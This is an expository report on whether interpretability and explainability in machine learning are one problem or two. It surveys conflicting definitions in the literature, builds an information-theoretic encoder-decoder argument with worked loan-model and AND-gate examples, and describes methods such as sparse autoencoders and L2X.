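# Interpretability and explainability: one problem or two?

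## What the two words mean and what the question is

In machine learning, interpretability and explainability refer to how well people can understand a model and its outputs. A machine-learning model is a program whose behaviour depends on numbers called parameters, which a training procedure adjusts until the program's outputs fit a set of examples. Large neural networks have billions of parameters, and no engineer can tell why a network produced a given output just by reading them. The field that works on this problem is usually called explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI.

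Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and the model rejects an applicant. The applicant wants to know which facts about her led to the rejection and what she would have to change to be approved. An auditor inspecting the same model wants to know what it has learned to detect in applications and the steps by which it then reaches a decision.

Sometimes one answer serves both the applicant and the auditor. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, uses logistic regression, a method that adds up weighted inputs and converts the sum into a probability. The inputs include the average age of a customer's accounts, the debt ratio and the number of late payments. Anyone with the list of weights can tell the applicant roughly what counted against her and tell the auditor roughly what the model uses. A neural network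 with thousands of inputs has no such list, and the two requests then seem to need different answers.

Researchers disagree about whether interpretability and explainability are one problem or two. Some hold what can be called the one-problem view, that explaining a model and understanding its features are equivalent tasks, provided both are stated relative to the data the model runs on. Others hold the distinct-goals view, that the tasks have different objects or purposes, so succeeding at one does not guarantee succeeding at the other. This disagreement is hard to see in the literature because researchers also disagree about which word names which task.

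### How authors use the words

Lipton complained that papers claimed interpretability for their models without defining it, and he sorted the existing proposals under two questions. "How does the model work?" covers transparency: whether a person could step through the whole calculation in reasonable time, whether each input and parameter has an intuitive meaning, and whether the training algorithm comes with guarantees. "What else can the model tell me?" covers post-hoc explanations, which researchers extract from a model after training, such as a plain-language sentence, a picture of what a network has learned, or a similar past case. Lipton used "interpretability" for both and called the division "not absolute", since some post-hoc techniques try to establish what individual parameters do, which is a matter of transparency.

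Later authors gave each question its own term. In *Interpretability and Explainability*, Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020) assign "How does the model work?" to interpretability and "What else can the model tell me?" to explanation methods. They also present Cynthia Rudin's distinction between models designed to be understandable and after-the-fact explanations of opaque ones. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) also distinguishes the two terms and credits Lipton for the distinction. Lipton was dividing a single concept, but later authors treat his division as one between two concepts.

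Many authors use the two words interchangeably. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, Mumuni and Mumuni (2025) call a model interpretable if people can understand its prediction mechanism from its architecture, and they describe explainability as the ability to state explicitly what informs a decision. They then say they will use the terms "loosely and interchangeably". Christoph Molnar also uses them interchangeably in *Interpretability*, a chapter of his textbook, but keeps "explanation" for accounts of individual predictions.

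Authors who distinguish the two words sometimes define them in opposite ways. In *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework now being revised, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology uses explainability for "how" a system made a decision and interpretability for "why" it did so and what the decision means to the user. *Explain to Decide* (Rogha, 2023) makes the same distinction. *Can temporal article-level credibility signals improve domain-level credibility prediction?* (2026) reverses it, using interpretability for how a model arrives at a decision and explainability for the reason someone can give afterwards for a specific output. A bank that buys an "interpretable" loan model could expect either an account of how the model works or a reason for each refusal, depending on which definition it had read.

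Definitions also disagree about whether domain knowledge, what experts already know about the subject, belongs to interpretability or explainability. Saeed and Omlin (2021), in *Explainable AI (XAI)*, quote three conflicting definitions from earlier surveys and add a fourth. In theirs, explainability provides insights to an audience that needs them, and interpretability is the degree to which those insights make sense given the audience's domain knowledge. The physicists Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026), in *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, instead define explainability by its link to domain knowledge. They say interpretability concerns only a model's structure and is "entirely data and domain-knowledge agnostic". For example, Newton's law of gravitation is equally interpretable whatever value the gravitational constant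 has. This definition is hard to reconcile with the one-problem view, which makes sense only if one can define interpretability relative to data.

Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, a paper that proposes a common framework for XAI methods, sorts the literature into three positions on how the two notions are related:

- Interpretability is a prerequisite for explainability, and models with transparent mechanisms can explain their outputs by default.
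- Explainable models are interpretable by default, but some interpretable models yield no valid explanation.
- The terms are interchangeable.

Zhong calls the review narrative and selective, and warns that it cannot show how common each position is. The sorting is also imprecise. The first entry combines two claims that a careful author might want to separate, since "prerequisite" makes transparency necessary for an explainable model, while "by default" makes it sufficient. Zhong puts Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter under this entry, but their *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) uses the phrase "interpretability (or explainability)", as if the two words were interchangeable.

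The prerequisite claim, read literally, belongs with the second entry, which Zhong attributes to the computer scientist Leilani Gilpin and her co-authors. Their paper, *Explaining Explanations*, requires an explanation to describe the system's internals in a way humans can understand, which it calls interpretability, and to describe accurately how the system operates, which it calls completeness. Gambhir and colleagues define the words differently but reach a similar ordering. They think that explainable models with no interpretability at all do not generally exist, because one must identify some component or behaviour of a model before relating it to physics. They think interpretable models that nobody can explain are fairly common. A technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability of machine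 learning (ML) models* (2025), also lists "post hoc interpretation" among the technical approaches towards explainability, which makes interpretation a means to explainability.

### From a quarrel over words to a question about models

Some of this disagreement is only about labels. NIST and an author who uses the two words the other way round could swap them without learning anything about a loan model. Other definitions settle the question in advance. *Tracing the Data Trail* (2026) calls interpretability a passive property of a model, and *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) reserves explainability for the methods that create explanations. A property and a set of methods are different kinds of thing, so under these definitions no discovery about neural networks could show that the two are the same.

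From here on, this report uses working definitions meant to leave open whether explainability and interpretability are one problem or two. Explainability is how far someone can account for a model's outputs in a form that a person can follow. Interpretability is how far someone can understand the features and internal workings that the model uses. When an author defines the words differently, the report presents that author's view in the author's own terms. Consistent definitions matter in practice because, as *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), a paper hostile to much of the field, charges, loose terminology lets some of XAI's defenders change their position when critics press them.

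Two researchers can accept both definitions and still disagree about whether solving one problem also solves the other. Suppose someone has an account of the loan model's decisions, across all the bank's applicants, that a person can follow. Do they also know which features the model uses and how it uses them? And would someone who knew this about the features also have an account of the decisions that a person could follow?

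The phrase "across all the applicants" matters because the one-problem view concerns a model's behaviour over a distribution, that is, its outputs on inputs drawn from a stated population. A single refusal is one of those outputs. The refused applicant wants a local explanation, which covers a single case, whereas a global explanation describes the model's behaviour in general.

### Models, data and bits

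Gambhir and colleagues define a model as any fixed function f_θ that turns an input x into a prediction f_θ(x), where θ stands for the parameters. A loan model might return "refuse" for an applicant with three late payments and a debt ratio of 0.45. Many models return probabilities, and a conditional distribution p(y|x) describes them better. For the same applicant, such a model might give p(refuse|x) = 0.9 and p(approve|x) = 0.1.

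A data distribution consists of the inputs to which people apply the model, together with how often each occurs. Here is one for 100 imaginary applicants:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
| Low debt | 40 | 10 |
| High debt | 10 | 40 |

Let the loan model refuse everyone with late payments and approve everyone else. Its rule makes no use of debt.

The distribution can change while the model stays the same. Lipton retells a case from Rich Caruana and colleagues, whose model for predicting death from pneumonia assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. These patients did die less often in the training data, because doctors had treated them more aggressively. A hospital that used the model for triage would have treated them less aggressively, which would have changed the population the prediction depended on.

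Entropy measures, in bits, how uncertain an outcome is before anyone observes it: H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y). The loan model refuses 50 of the 100 applicants, so its decision has an entropy of 1 bit. If it refused only 10 of them, the entropy would be about 0.47 bits.

Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another, averaged over the distribution: I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X), where H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains once X is known. Late payments determine the decision, so the mutual information between them and the decision is 1 bit. Debt determines it only partly. The model refuses 40 of the 50 applicants with high debt and 10 of the 50 with low debt, which leaves about 0.72 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.28 bits. This figure depends on who applies. If the applicants were spread evenly, with 25 in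 each cell of the table, the same model would give zero mutual information between debt and decision.

Researchers often compare two distributions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ p(y) log₂(p(y)/q(y)). It is the average number of extra bits needed to encode outcomes that follow P using a code designed for Q. If a model refuses a certain kind of applicant half the time, and an account of the model predicts refusal three quarters of the time, the divergence is about 0.21 bits. Exchanging P and Q gives about 0.19, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense, but it is zero exactly when the two distributions agree. Averaging it over the data distribution gives one way to score how closely an account tracks a model's outputs. Mutual information is the divergence between the joint distribution of two variables and the one they would have if they were independent.

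Description length is the number of bits needed to write something down in an agreed code. A complete table of decisions for ten yes-or-no inputs takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 bits, one for each combination. If the parties have already agreed that the rule has the form "refuse when a certain input is yes", four bits are enough to name the input. The length therefore depends on the code they choose. Gambhir and colleagues liken interpretability to description length in the sense of Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object. Lipton, discussing whether a person could work through a model by hand, distinguishes the size of the model from the work needed for a single prediction. A decision tree ten questions deep can have 1,024 endpoints, but each applicant passes through only ten questions.

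### Features, mechanisms and interventions

A feature, in the sense that matters for this dispute, is a property of the input that the model computes or represents and that affects its output. Statisticians often use the word for every input column. If the bank supplies monthly debt payments of $900 and monthly income of $2,000, and the model divides the payments by the income to reach its decision, then the debt ratio of 0.45 is a feature even though no column contains it.

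Features are harder to locate inside a neural network. The network consists of layers of units, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The resulting number is the unit's activation. If a unit has a weight of 2 on late payments and −1 on years of credit history, its activation is 4 for someone with three late payments and two years of history. A feature may correspond to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of weights across several units, rather than to a single unit. For example, if a direction has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two units whose activations are 3 and 4, the strength of the feature is 5. One unit can be part of many such patterns, so researchers often learn little from inspecting units one at a time.

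Researchers can find these directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network trained on the activations a model produces on some chosen data. Its encoder turns a list of activations a into coefficients cᵢ, most of them zero, and its decoder rebuilds a as a sum Σ cᵢdᵢ of learned directions dᵢ, which together make up the dictionary. In a common version, training minimises ‖a − Σ cᵢdᵢ‖² + λ Σ |cᵢ|. The first term penalises reconstruction error, the second penalises large coefficients and so pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the weight of the second relative to the first. A dictionary that contains the direction (0.6, 0.8) can rewrite the activations (3, 4) as 5 times that entry. Real dictionaries have thousands of entries or far more, and someone still has to look at the inputs that activate an entry and decide what, if anything, it stands for.

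A mechanism is the series of internal steps by which a model turns an input into an output. Different mechanisms can produce the same output. For example, a program that computes 2 × (3 + 4) and one that computes (2 × 3) + (2 × 4) both return 14.

Researchers investigate mechanisms partly through interventions, which are deliberate changes to an input or an internal state made to see their effects. An auditor might set the activation of 4 in the example above to zero and rerun the rest of the network. Interventions on inputs can lead to a different conclusion than the record of past decisions. In the table of 100 applicants, the model refuses 80% of those with high debt and only 20% of those with low debt. Yet if the auditor changes only the debt entry in each applicant's file and reruns the model, all 100 decisions stay the same. Changing the late-payments entry instead reverses all of them.

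## The case that they are one problem

Anyone who explains a model's behaviour across a population has to name a property of the inputs and say what the model does when that property is present, for instance that it refuses applicants with late payments. The one-problem view starts from this observation. If the best explanation of a model's outputs always includes the features those outputs depend on, then people looking for the explanation and people looking for the features will find the same thing.

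No published work appears to argue for the full equivalence in these terms, so the argument below is a reconstruction. It draws on Wolf, Galanti and Hazan's *A Formal Approach to Explainability* (2019) for the link between explanations and internal representations, and on Zhu and Rudzicz's *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) for the idea of measuring explanations in bits. It joins them with minimum description length, a statistical principle that the best account of some data is the one that gives the shortest total description.

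### An account in two parts

Let f be the model and D the data distribution. An account of f over D consists of an encoder φ, which extracts features from an input, and a decoder g, which predicts the model's output from those features alone. For the loan model, φ might extract only whether the applicant has late payments, and g might predict refusal if they do and approval if they don't.

A good account is short and predicts well. One can add up both requirements in bits:

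L(φ) + L(g) + n · E_D[KL(f(x) ‖ g(φ(x)))]

Here L is description length in an agreed code, KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and n is the number of inputs the account must cover. Lower scores are better. The first two terms are the bits needed to state the account, which count once regardless of n. The last term is the bits the account loses, which add up over all n inputs.

These are the extra bits needed to record the model's actual outputs using a code based on the account's predictions. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) explains, the record is shortest on average when the predictions match the true probabilities.

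In the table of 100 applicants, an account that uses only debt loses at least the 0.72 bits per applicant that debt leaves uncertain, or 72 bits in total. The account that uses late payments loses none, so it has the lower score unless it takes at least 72 more bits to state.

The lost bits also connect the accuracy of the explanation to the choice of features. For any given encoder, the best unrestricted decoder predicts the model's average output probabilities among the inputs that share a feature value. With that decoder, the average loss per input is

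I(X;Y) − I(φ(X);Y),

which is the information that the whole input carries about the output, minus the information that the features carry about it. The first quantity depends only on the model and the distribution, so nobody can change it by choosing a different account. Among accounts of equal length, then, making the explanation more accurate and finding features that are more informative about the output are the same task.

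Suppose someone has found the pair with the lowest score. The encoder identifies the features and the whole pair is the explanation, so anyone who has the explanation also has the features. Someone who has only the encoder from that pair can run the model on inputs drawn from D, record its outputs for each feature value, and fit the missing decoder to those records. With enough data, they can do this without looking inside the model.

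### How much of this has been published

Wolf and colleagues give the closest published definition of an equivalence between explanations and features. Their explanation function takes an input and the model's output and returns something a person should be able to follow, such as a picture with the relevant region highlighted. They split the model into a representation of the input, typically a layer's activations, and a classifier that uses that representation.

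A representation is consistent with an explanation function if inputs with similar explanations always have similar representations, and explainable by the function if inputs with similar representations always have similar explanations. A representation with both properties is equivalent to the explanation function. As the tolerances for similarity in both definitions shrink to zero together, two inputs receive the same explanation exactly when the model represents them the same way.

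Suppose a layer of a loan model records both late payments and debt, while the explanation gives only the number of late payments. Two applicants with three late payments each and different debts would get the same explanation despite having different representations. The layer is explainable by this explanation function but not consistent with it. Adding debt to the explanation would make the layer and the explanation function equivalent.

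Some explanations have this equivalence and others lack it, and Wolf and colleagues do not claim that good explanations must have it. They prove that if no layer magnifies differences by more than a fixed factor, one half of the equivalence, consistency, carries forward from a layer to later ones, and the other half, explainability, carries back to earlier ones. They also study a common way to explain image classifiers, which shows how strongly each pixel affects the score of the predicted class. Under smoothness assumptions, they prove a version of explainability for this method that requires the representations to have similar derivatives as well as similar values.

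Two of their other definitions correspond to the accuracy term in the score. An explanation function is valid if one can recover the model's output from the explanation with little expected error over D. An explanation function is complete if no information in the input that is independent of the explanation predicts the output well. They prove that, for models with two possible outputs, a valid explanation function is also complete. If one can recover the output from the explanation, anything else that predicts the output must overlap with the explanation.

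Zhu and Rudzicz use mutual information directly. They treat the input X, the target Y and the explanation E as random variables, and call I(X;E) the relevance of the explanation and I(Y;E) its informativeness. If the explanation consists of the extracted features, high informativeness is the same as a small loss in the score above.

They tried to measure both quantities on e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labeled by whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. They compared words that human annotators had highlighted with explanations that ChatGPT wrote after receiving both sentences and the label. They converted each text into a list of numbers with one of three language models, then estimated both quantities from those numbers. With OpenAI's model, relevance was 3.41 nats for the highlighted words and 2.88 for the written explanations (a nat is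 about 1.44 bits). Informativeness was 0.003 and −0.002 nats, respectively.

Those last figures are hard to take at face value. A three-way label can carry up to 1.1 nats of information, mutual information cannot be negative, and ChatGPT had access to the label it was explaining. The estimates near zero probably reflect the measuring procedure more than the texts. The experiment also used the dataset's own label as its target, not a model's prediction. It shows how hard these quantities are to estimate for real text, but it does not test whether explanations and features coincide.

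Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues define a similar score in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026). It adds the length of an explanation to the number of bits needed to correct it until it matches the model's behaviour. But they prefer to set a minimum accuracy and look for the shortest explanation that reaches it, because researchers have full access to the model and do not have to infer it from noisy data.

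They also require two interpretations of a model to agree. Explaining the model's parts directly must give the same result as working out what those parts compute and then explaining that. Their example is a network that classifies animals and their colours, and whose parts seem to mix the two tasks. They rewrite it as two separate mechanisms with the same input-output behaviour, and the explanation built from the new parts then matches the explanation of the original network's observed behaviour.

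Gauderis and colleagues come closer than anyone else in the literature to saying outright that the two tasks have one answer, but they impose this agreement as a condition on good interpretations and do not derive it. They also reject accounts that match only the outputs, because such accounts describe what a model does but not how. In their framework, a faithful explanation must contain enough detail to reconstruct what each explained component computes.

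A sparse autoencoder can already serve both interpretability and explainability. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey, in *Interpretability as Compression* (2024), treat it as a way to send a model's activations to someone else in as few bits as possible. The learned dictionary contains the features, and the list of active entries explains a particular set of activations. They recommend minimising description length rather than the number of active entries, because when the two diverge, the shorter description gives more intuitive features. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) adds a step that describes the active entries in ordinary language, and this description becomes the explanation of the activations. In both papers, though, the receiver reconstructs the model's activations, not its outputs.

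Second-hand evidence also suggests that many researchers hold some form of the one-problem view. Benjamin Leblanc, in *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning*, reports that people often see interpretability and explainability as "two independent means for one single end", but he argues against treating them as substitutes. The view he describes is weaker than the claim that the two are equivalent, because two methods can serve the same end, such as checking a loan model for errors, and still give their users different knowledge.

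### One model and several populations

A very small model is enough to show how the features and the explanation depend on the data. The model f(x) = x₁ AND x₂ returns 1 when both of its binary inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise.

If the inputs are independent fair coin flips, the output is 1 a quarter of the time and its entropy is 0.811 bits. Someone who knows only x₁ can be sure of the output when x₁ = 0, but when x₁ = 1, 0 and 1 are equally likely. On average, half a bit of uncertainty remains, so x₁ alone provides 0.311 bits of information about the output.

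Now suppose x₂ always equals x₁, but the model is unchanged. The output then equals x₁, its entropy is 1 bit, and x₁ alone supplies all of it.

Whether the best account includes x₂ also depends on how many inputs it has to cover. Suppose that mentioning x₂ and saying how it combines with x₁ makes the account ten bits longer. Including x₂ is worthwhile once leaving it out would lose more than ten bits in total across those inputs.

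| How often x₂ equals x₁ | Entropy of the output | Bits that x₁ supplies | Bits lost per input without x₂ | When adding x₂ lowers the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.811 | 0.311 | 0.500 | above 20 inputs |
| 90% | 0.993 | 0.758 | 0.234 | above 42 inputs |
| 100% | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.000 | never |

For 30 inputs in which x₁ and x₂ are independent, the best of these accounts has both as features, and its explanation is "the output is 1 when both are 1". If x₂ instead matches x₁ nine times out of ten, the best account has one feature, x₁, and its explanation is "the output is 0 when x₁ is 0 and almost always 1 when x₁ is 1". If x₂ always matches x₁, the explanation becomes "the output equals x₁". The features and the explanation depend on the same score, so a change in the data that alters one can alter the other.

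In the last row, an account that uses only x₂ does exactly as well as one that uses only x₁. Each account still pairs an explanation with a feature, but the data give no reason to choose between them.

The model returns 0 when x₁ is 1 and x₂ is 0, so one could object that "the output equals x₁" is false of it. In *The Limits of AI Explainability*, Rao (2025) defines an explanation as a function that approximates the model and that people can interpret. He measures its error both on average over the data distribution and in the worst case over all possible inputs. "The output equals x₁" has no average error when the two inputs always match, but it fails in the worst case. The one-problem argument uses average error, since the worst case here involves inputs that the stated population does not contain.

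### When the output is its own feature

So far, nothing prevents the encoder from computing the model's output and passing it on as the only feature. For the AND model, φ(x) could be x₁ AND x₂, with a decoder that copies the result. This account loses no bits, but it explains the output only by restating it.

The length terms do not solve this problem, because the AND rule has to go in either the encoder or the decoder and takes about as many bits in each. The same holds for a large network. Copying all of it into the encoder takes many bits, but if the account has to cover enough inputs, a full copy will have a lower score than any account that loses bits. The score controls the total length of an account, but it does not determine where the features end and the rule for using them begins.

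Wolf and colleagues' definitions allow the same trick. An explanation function that returns only the model's output is perfectly valid, and for models with two possible outputs, by their theorem it is also complete.

A related result concerns the information bottleneck, a method for finding a variable T that keeps little information about the input and much about the output. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) proves that when the input fully determines the output, every optimal trade-off can be achieved by a trivial T that reports the output with some fixed probability and otherwise reports a constant. For the AND model with independent inputs, a variable that reveals the output half the time and is otherwise blank carries about 0.406 bits about both the input and the output. No variable with 0.406 bits about the input can carry more about the output, because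 everything T carries about the output is also information about the input. The trivial variables are still nearly optimal when the input almost determines the output.

Practical explanation methods have the same weakness. Suppose a method explains each loan decision by showing one entry from the application, and it shows the applicant's age after every refusal and the postcode after every approval. Age and postcode may have nothing to do with the decisions, yet anyone who notices the pattern can predict every decision from which entry is shown. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that methods starting from the predicted class can leave out features that count against that class, making it look more likely than it is.

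*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an attempt to exploit the weakness on a dataset of movie reviews. The researchers chose words from each review by how strongly they are associated with the label a model had predicted, and used nothing else from the model. They then scored the chosen words with EVAL-X, a set of metrics meant to flag explanations that merely encode the prediction. The metrics did not flag explanations of 10 to 100 words or word fragments. With access to the evaluating model, the researchers could often evade the metrics with a single well-chosen word.

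The one-problem claim is therefore substantive only if people agree beforehand which encoders and decoders they will accept. For the AND model, they might require each feature to depend on a single input, which rules out the output as a feature. If the inputs are independent, the only lossless account still allowed uses x₁ and x₂ as features and leaves the AND rule to the decoder. A claim about which features the model uses can then be wrong, such as the claim that it uses x₁ alone.

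Several authors have proposed restrictions that serve this purpose, although none of them offers a complete solution:

- *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) restricts the encoder. Learning which features a method selected must not change the probability of any label, and the selection must not reveal the features that the method left out. The method that switches between age and postcode fails this test.
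- Rao restricts length, and accepts only explanations that a program of at most k bits can compute. For each k there is then a lowest achievable error, which cannot rise as k grows. But a Rao explanation is a single function from inputs to outputs, so the limit on length does not separate the features from the rule.
- Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, restrict how people may read an explanation. If any one-to-one assignment of texts to models were acceptable, "model 7" would be a perfectly faithful explanation of the seventh model on a list. They therefore require a fixed program that can compute the model's output probabilities from the explanation and an input.

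Suzuki and Wang also prove a limit on such explanations. They show that the length of a completely faithful explanation, plus a measure of the model's error in predicting its environment, must be at least the average complexity of the correct outputs given the inputs, up to small terms. A model that predicts a complex environment well therefore has no short, completely faithful explanation. This result is compatible with the one-problem view, because the two tasks can have the same solution even if that solution is too long to read. In most realistic cases, both the applicant and the auditor would have to accept an account that leaves out some information.

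### The three conditions

The equivalence holds if both tasks use the same distribution and choose from the same admissible encoders and decoders, and if the model's outputs are the only thing to explain.

The condition on the distribution matters most when one person wants a local explanation and another wants a global one. Strictly, the population for a single refused applicant contains only her. The shortest account of that population uses no features and predicts "refuse", which she already knows. A useful local explanation needs a larger population, such as similar applicants or altered versions of her file. The auditor looks at everyone who applies, so the applicant and the auditor may arrive at different features without either being wrong. Zhu and Rudzicz cite a general result of this kind by Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), which is that an explanation that is faithful locally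 may not be faithful on a different data distribution.

The condition on encoders and decoders can fail because people differ in what they can follow. An engineer may accept a direction in a network's activations, but an applicant needs something like "late payments". If explanations may use only everyday properties and interpretations may use any direction, the best explanation may not be the best interpretation. Mathematics alone cannot settle which properties to allow. Wolf and colleagues say they cannot formalise whether humans will understand an explanation. Gauderis and colleagues separate the length of a model's description from the effort of connecting its parts to human concepts, which they regard as dependent on the interpreter.

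The condition that only outputs need explaining excludes questions about mechanism. For example, the programs NOT (NOT x₁ OR NOT x₂) and x₁ AND x₂ give the same output for every input. Any account that fits one fits the other equally well, so a score based on fit cannot show which program a computer is running.

The same difficulty arises for people who want to know why a network behaves as it does. For example, one circuit with eight binary inputs returns TRUE for all 256 combinations. The account with the lowest score has no features and predicts TRUE every time. This account is correct, but it doesn't explain why the circuit's wiring always produces TRUE. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is interested in explanations that do. *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* describes ARC's aim of understanding a network's insides well enough to verify that it will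 not behave dangerously in unforeseen situations. ARC proposes its own method for grading such explanations, called surprise accounting.

Once someone grants all three conditions, the equivalence follows almost from the definitions, and a critic could complain that the argument depends entirely on the conditions. There is a good reply for the first two. People who ask for an explanation seldom say which population they mean or which properties they are willing to hear about. Two people who disagree can often settle both by agreement, and some apparent differences between explaining a model and interpreting it would then disappear. But someone who is curious about the mechanism can't accept the condition about outputs without giving up that question.

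### Less formal arguments

Some researchers reach similar conclusions without mathematics. John Wentworth, in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, disputes the common belief that causal diagrams are easy to interpret and neural networks are not. In his example diagram, the season affects both rain and sprinkler use, either of which can make the pavement wet and therefore slippery. The diagram looks easy to understand, but he points out that the calculations never use the words "rain" and "sprinkler". One could replace them with random strings, or use the same mathematics to model how room temperature and exercise affect someone's sleep.

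Wentworth concludes that interpretability consists in connecting a model's internal symbols to things outside the model. Checking whether a node labelled "tree" tracks trees is the same problem as checking whether a neuron does. Wentworth does not discuss explainability, but one can extend his argument to it. The explanation "refused because of late payments" helps an applicant only if the quantity the model used corresponds to late payments. Someone must therefore make the connection that Wentworth calls interpretability before anyone can give her a reliable explanation.

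A commenter agreed with the main point but objected that size matters too. If a problem takes 5 unlabelled parameters in a probabilistic program and 5,000 in a neural network, it is reasonable to call the network less interpretable. If the program takes a trillion and the network a quadrillion, neither is interpretable in practice. The score already reflects size, because L(φ) and L(g) grow with the size of the account whether or not its parts have labels.

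In *EIS II*, part of a series on interpretability for engineers, Stephen Casper argues more broadly that interpretability tools are interchangeable with other ways of describing, evaluating and debugging models. Test accuracy, an input that makes the model fail, a known bias in the dataset and an account of the circuit behind some behaviour are all useful if they help engineers learn or do what they want. He once drafted a definition covering any method that helps people predict or describe something new about a system, but he no longer thinks the choice of definition matters much. He quotes Krishnan (2020), who argues that interpretability is usually a means to a further end and that researchers should state their problems in terms of that end.

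Casper illustrates this with a parable based on a real failure from 2015, when a Google image classifier labelled Black people as gorillas. In it, Alice studies the network's neurons and weights and develops a detailed hypothesis about the error. Another researcher edits the model based on her hypothesis, but the hypothesis is imperfect, and the model now labels many gorillas as human. Bob knows nothing about neural networks, but he notices that the training data contain very few Black people. He suggests collecting more representative data and retraining, which mostly fixes the problem.

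The parable supports Casper's claim about engineering but gives little support to the equivalence. Bob repairs the model without learning which features it used before or after, while Alice learns something about its features but fails to repair it. If both are doing interpretability in Casper's broad sense, then a person can succeed at it without understanding any features. Casper groups the two tasks together because they share a purpose, whereas the encoder-decoder argument is that their answers contain the same information.

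Participants in an online discussion of language-model research distinguished more precisely between functional understanding, which concerns how outputs depend on inputs, and representational understanding, which concerns the model's components. One argued that people ultimately care only about the inputs and outputs. In this view, studying the internals is often a good way to understand these, but researchers can skip it whenever they find useful generalisations about behaviour directly. Another agreed that functional understanding was the goal and wanted to keep calling it interpretability, because researchers have long used both "interpretability" and "explainability" for building a simpler model that predicts a larger one. The first shared that goal but objected to the name, arguing that research that ignores a model's internals does not interpret them.

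## Methods that look for features and explanations together

Since 2018, researchers have built several methods that apply something like the encoder-decoder argument. Each method optimises a single quantity, usually measured in bits, and its result can serve both as a list of features and as at least part of an explanation. The methods differ in what they allow as a feature and in the distribution they average over.

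### Showing the few inputs that matter

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her may want to see only the few entries in her file that mattered most. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Explain*, turned this into an optimisation problem. Their method, L2X, takes an already trained model and a number k that the user chooses. For each input x it selects a set S of k entries, and it makes the selected entries X_S as informative as possible about the model's output Y:

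maximise I(X_S; Y), where S may depend on x.

The average is over the whole population of inputs, and Y is the model's output, whether or not it is correct. Two applicants can get different explanations, but the same selector, trained on the whole population, produces both.

Chen and colleagues prove that the best selector also solves a coding problem. For each x, it picks the set that minimises the expected value of log₂ 1/p(Y|x_S). This is the number of bits needed to record the model's output with a code meant for someone who knows only the selected entries. This quantity corresponds to the accuracy part of the encoder-decoder score. L2X fixes the number of features in advance at k instead of penalising the length of the account.

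A long text has too many possible sets of ten words to check them all, and p(Y|x_S) is usually unknown. Chen and colleagues therefore train two networks together. The selector gives each entry a weight and samples up to k entries according to the weights. The sampling is smoothed so that training can adjust the weights gradually. The predictor receives the input with all other entries set to zero and predicts the model's output. The average log-probability it assigns to that output is, apart from a constant, a lower bound on the mutual information, so training can improve both networks by raising it. After training, the selector ranks the entries of a new input in a single pass, and the top k are the explanation.

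The AND model illustrates how the method works and how it can go wrong. Let both inputs be independent fair coin flips and let k be 1. When the inputs are (0, 1), showing x₁ = 0 settles the output and incurs no penalty, whereas showing x₂ = 1 leaves the output at even odds and incurs a penalty of one bit. The best selector therefore shows a 0 whenever there is one, and a 1 only when both inputs are 1. The formula gives that last case a one-bit penalty because a single 1 leaves even odds. But a predictor trained on enough selections will learn that a 1 appears only when the output is 1. It can then determine every output from a single entry, because the selector has already computed the AND. A 0 is still a good explanation, but "x₁ = 1" is a poor explanation of an output that also required x₂ = 1.

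Chen and colleagues first tested L2X on four artificial datasets with ten inputs each, where they knew which inputs determined the output. L2X ranked the right inputs higher than five other methods did on two of the datasets, and matched the best of them on the other two. In one of the datasets where L2X did best, the inputs that mattered depended roughly on the sign of the first input, so no fixed list of inputs would have been right for every case.

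They then used L2X to explain a network that classifies film reviews as positive or negative with about 90% accuracy. The reviews averaged 231 words, and L2X selected ten words from each. Given only those ten words, the network gave the same classification as before on over 90% of the test reviews. Human annotators who saw the ten words for 500 reviews agreed with the network 84.4% of the time. The figure for people who read the whole review, which Chen and colleagues took from an earlier paper, was 83.3%. When L2X selected one sentence per review for a second network, that network gave the same classification about 85% of the time, and annotators agreed with it 77.4% of the time. For a network that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, four of the 49 patches in an image were enough to reproduce 95.8% of its decisions.

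The annotators' results are evidence against the crudest kind of cheating, since nobody could guess a verdict from ten arbitrary words. A subtler kind remains possible. If the network classifies a mixed review as positive, a selector that has read the whole review can show only the praise, and the network and the annotators would then both confirm the verdict. This may be why the annotators did slightly better with ten words than with the full text.

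Mutual information is not the only way to score a group of inputs. Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2022), in *A Functional Information Perspective on Model Interpretation*, measure how much the group contributes to the network's functional entropy. For a positive function f of the input, functional entropy is E[f log f] − E[f] log E[f]. It is zero when f has the same value for every input, and positive otherwise. To make it tractable they use the log-Sobolev inequality, which in its standard form for normally distributed inputs with covariance Σ is

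E[f log f] − E[f] log E[f] ≤ ½ E[∇fᵀ Σ ∇f / f].

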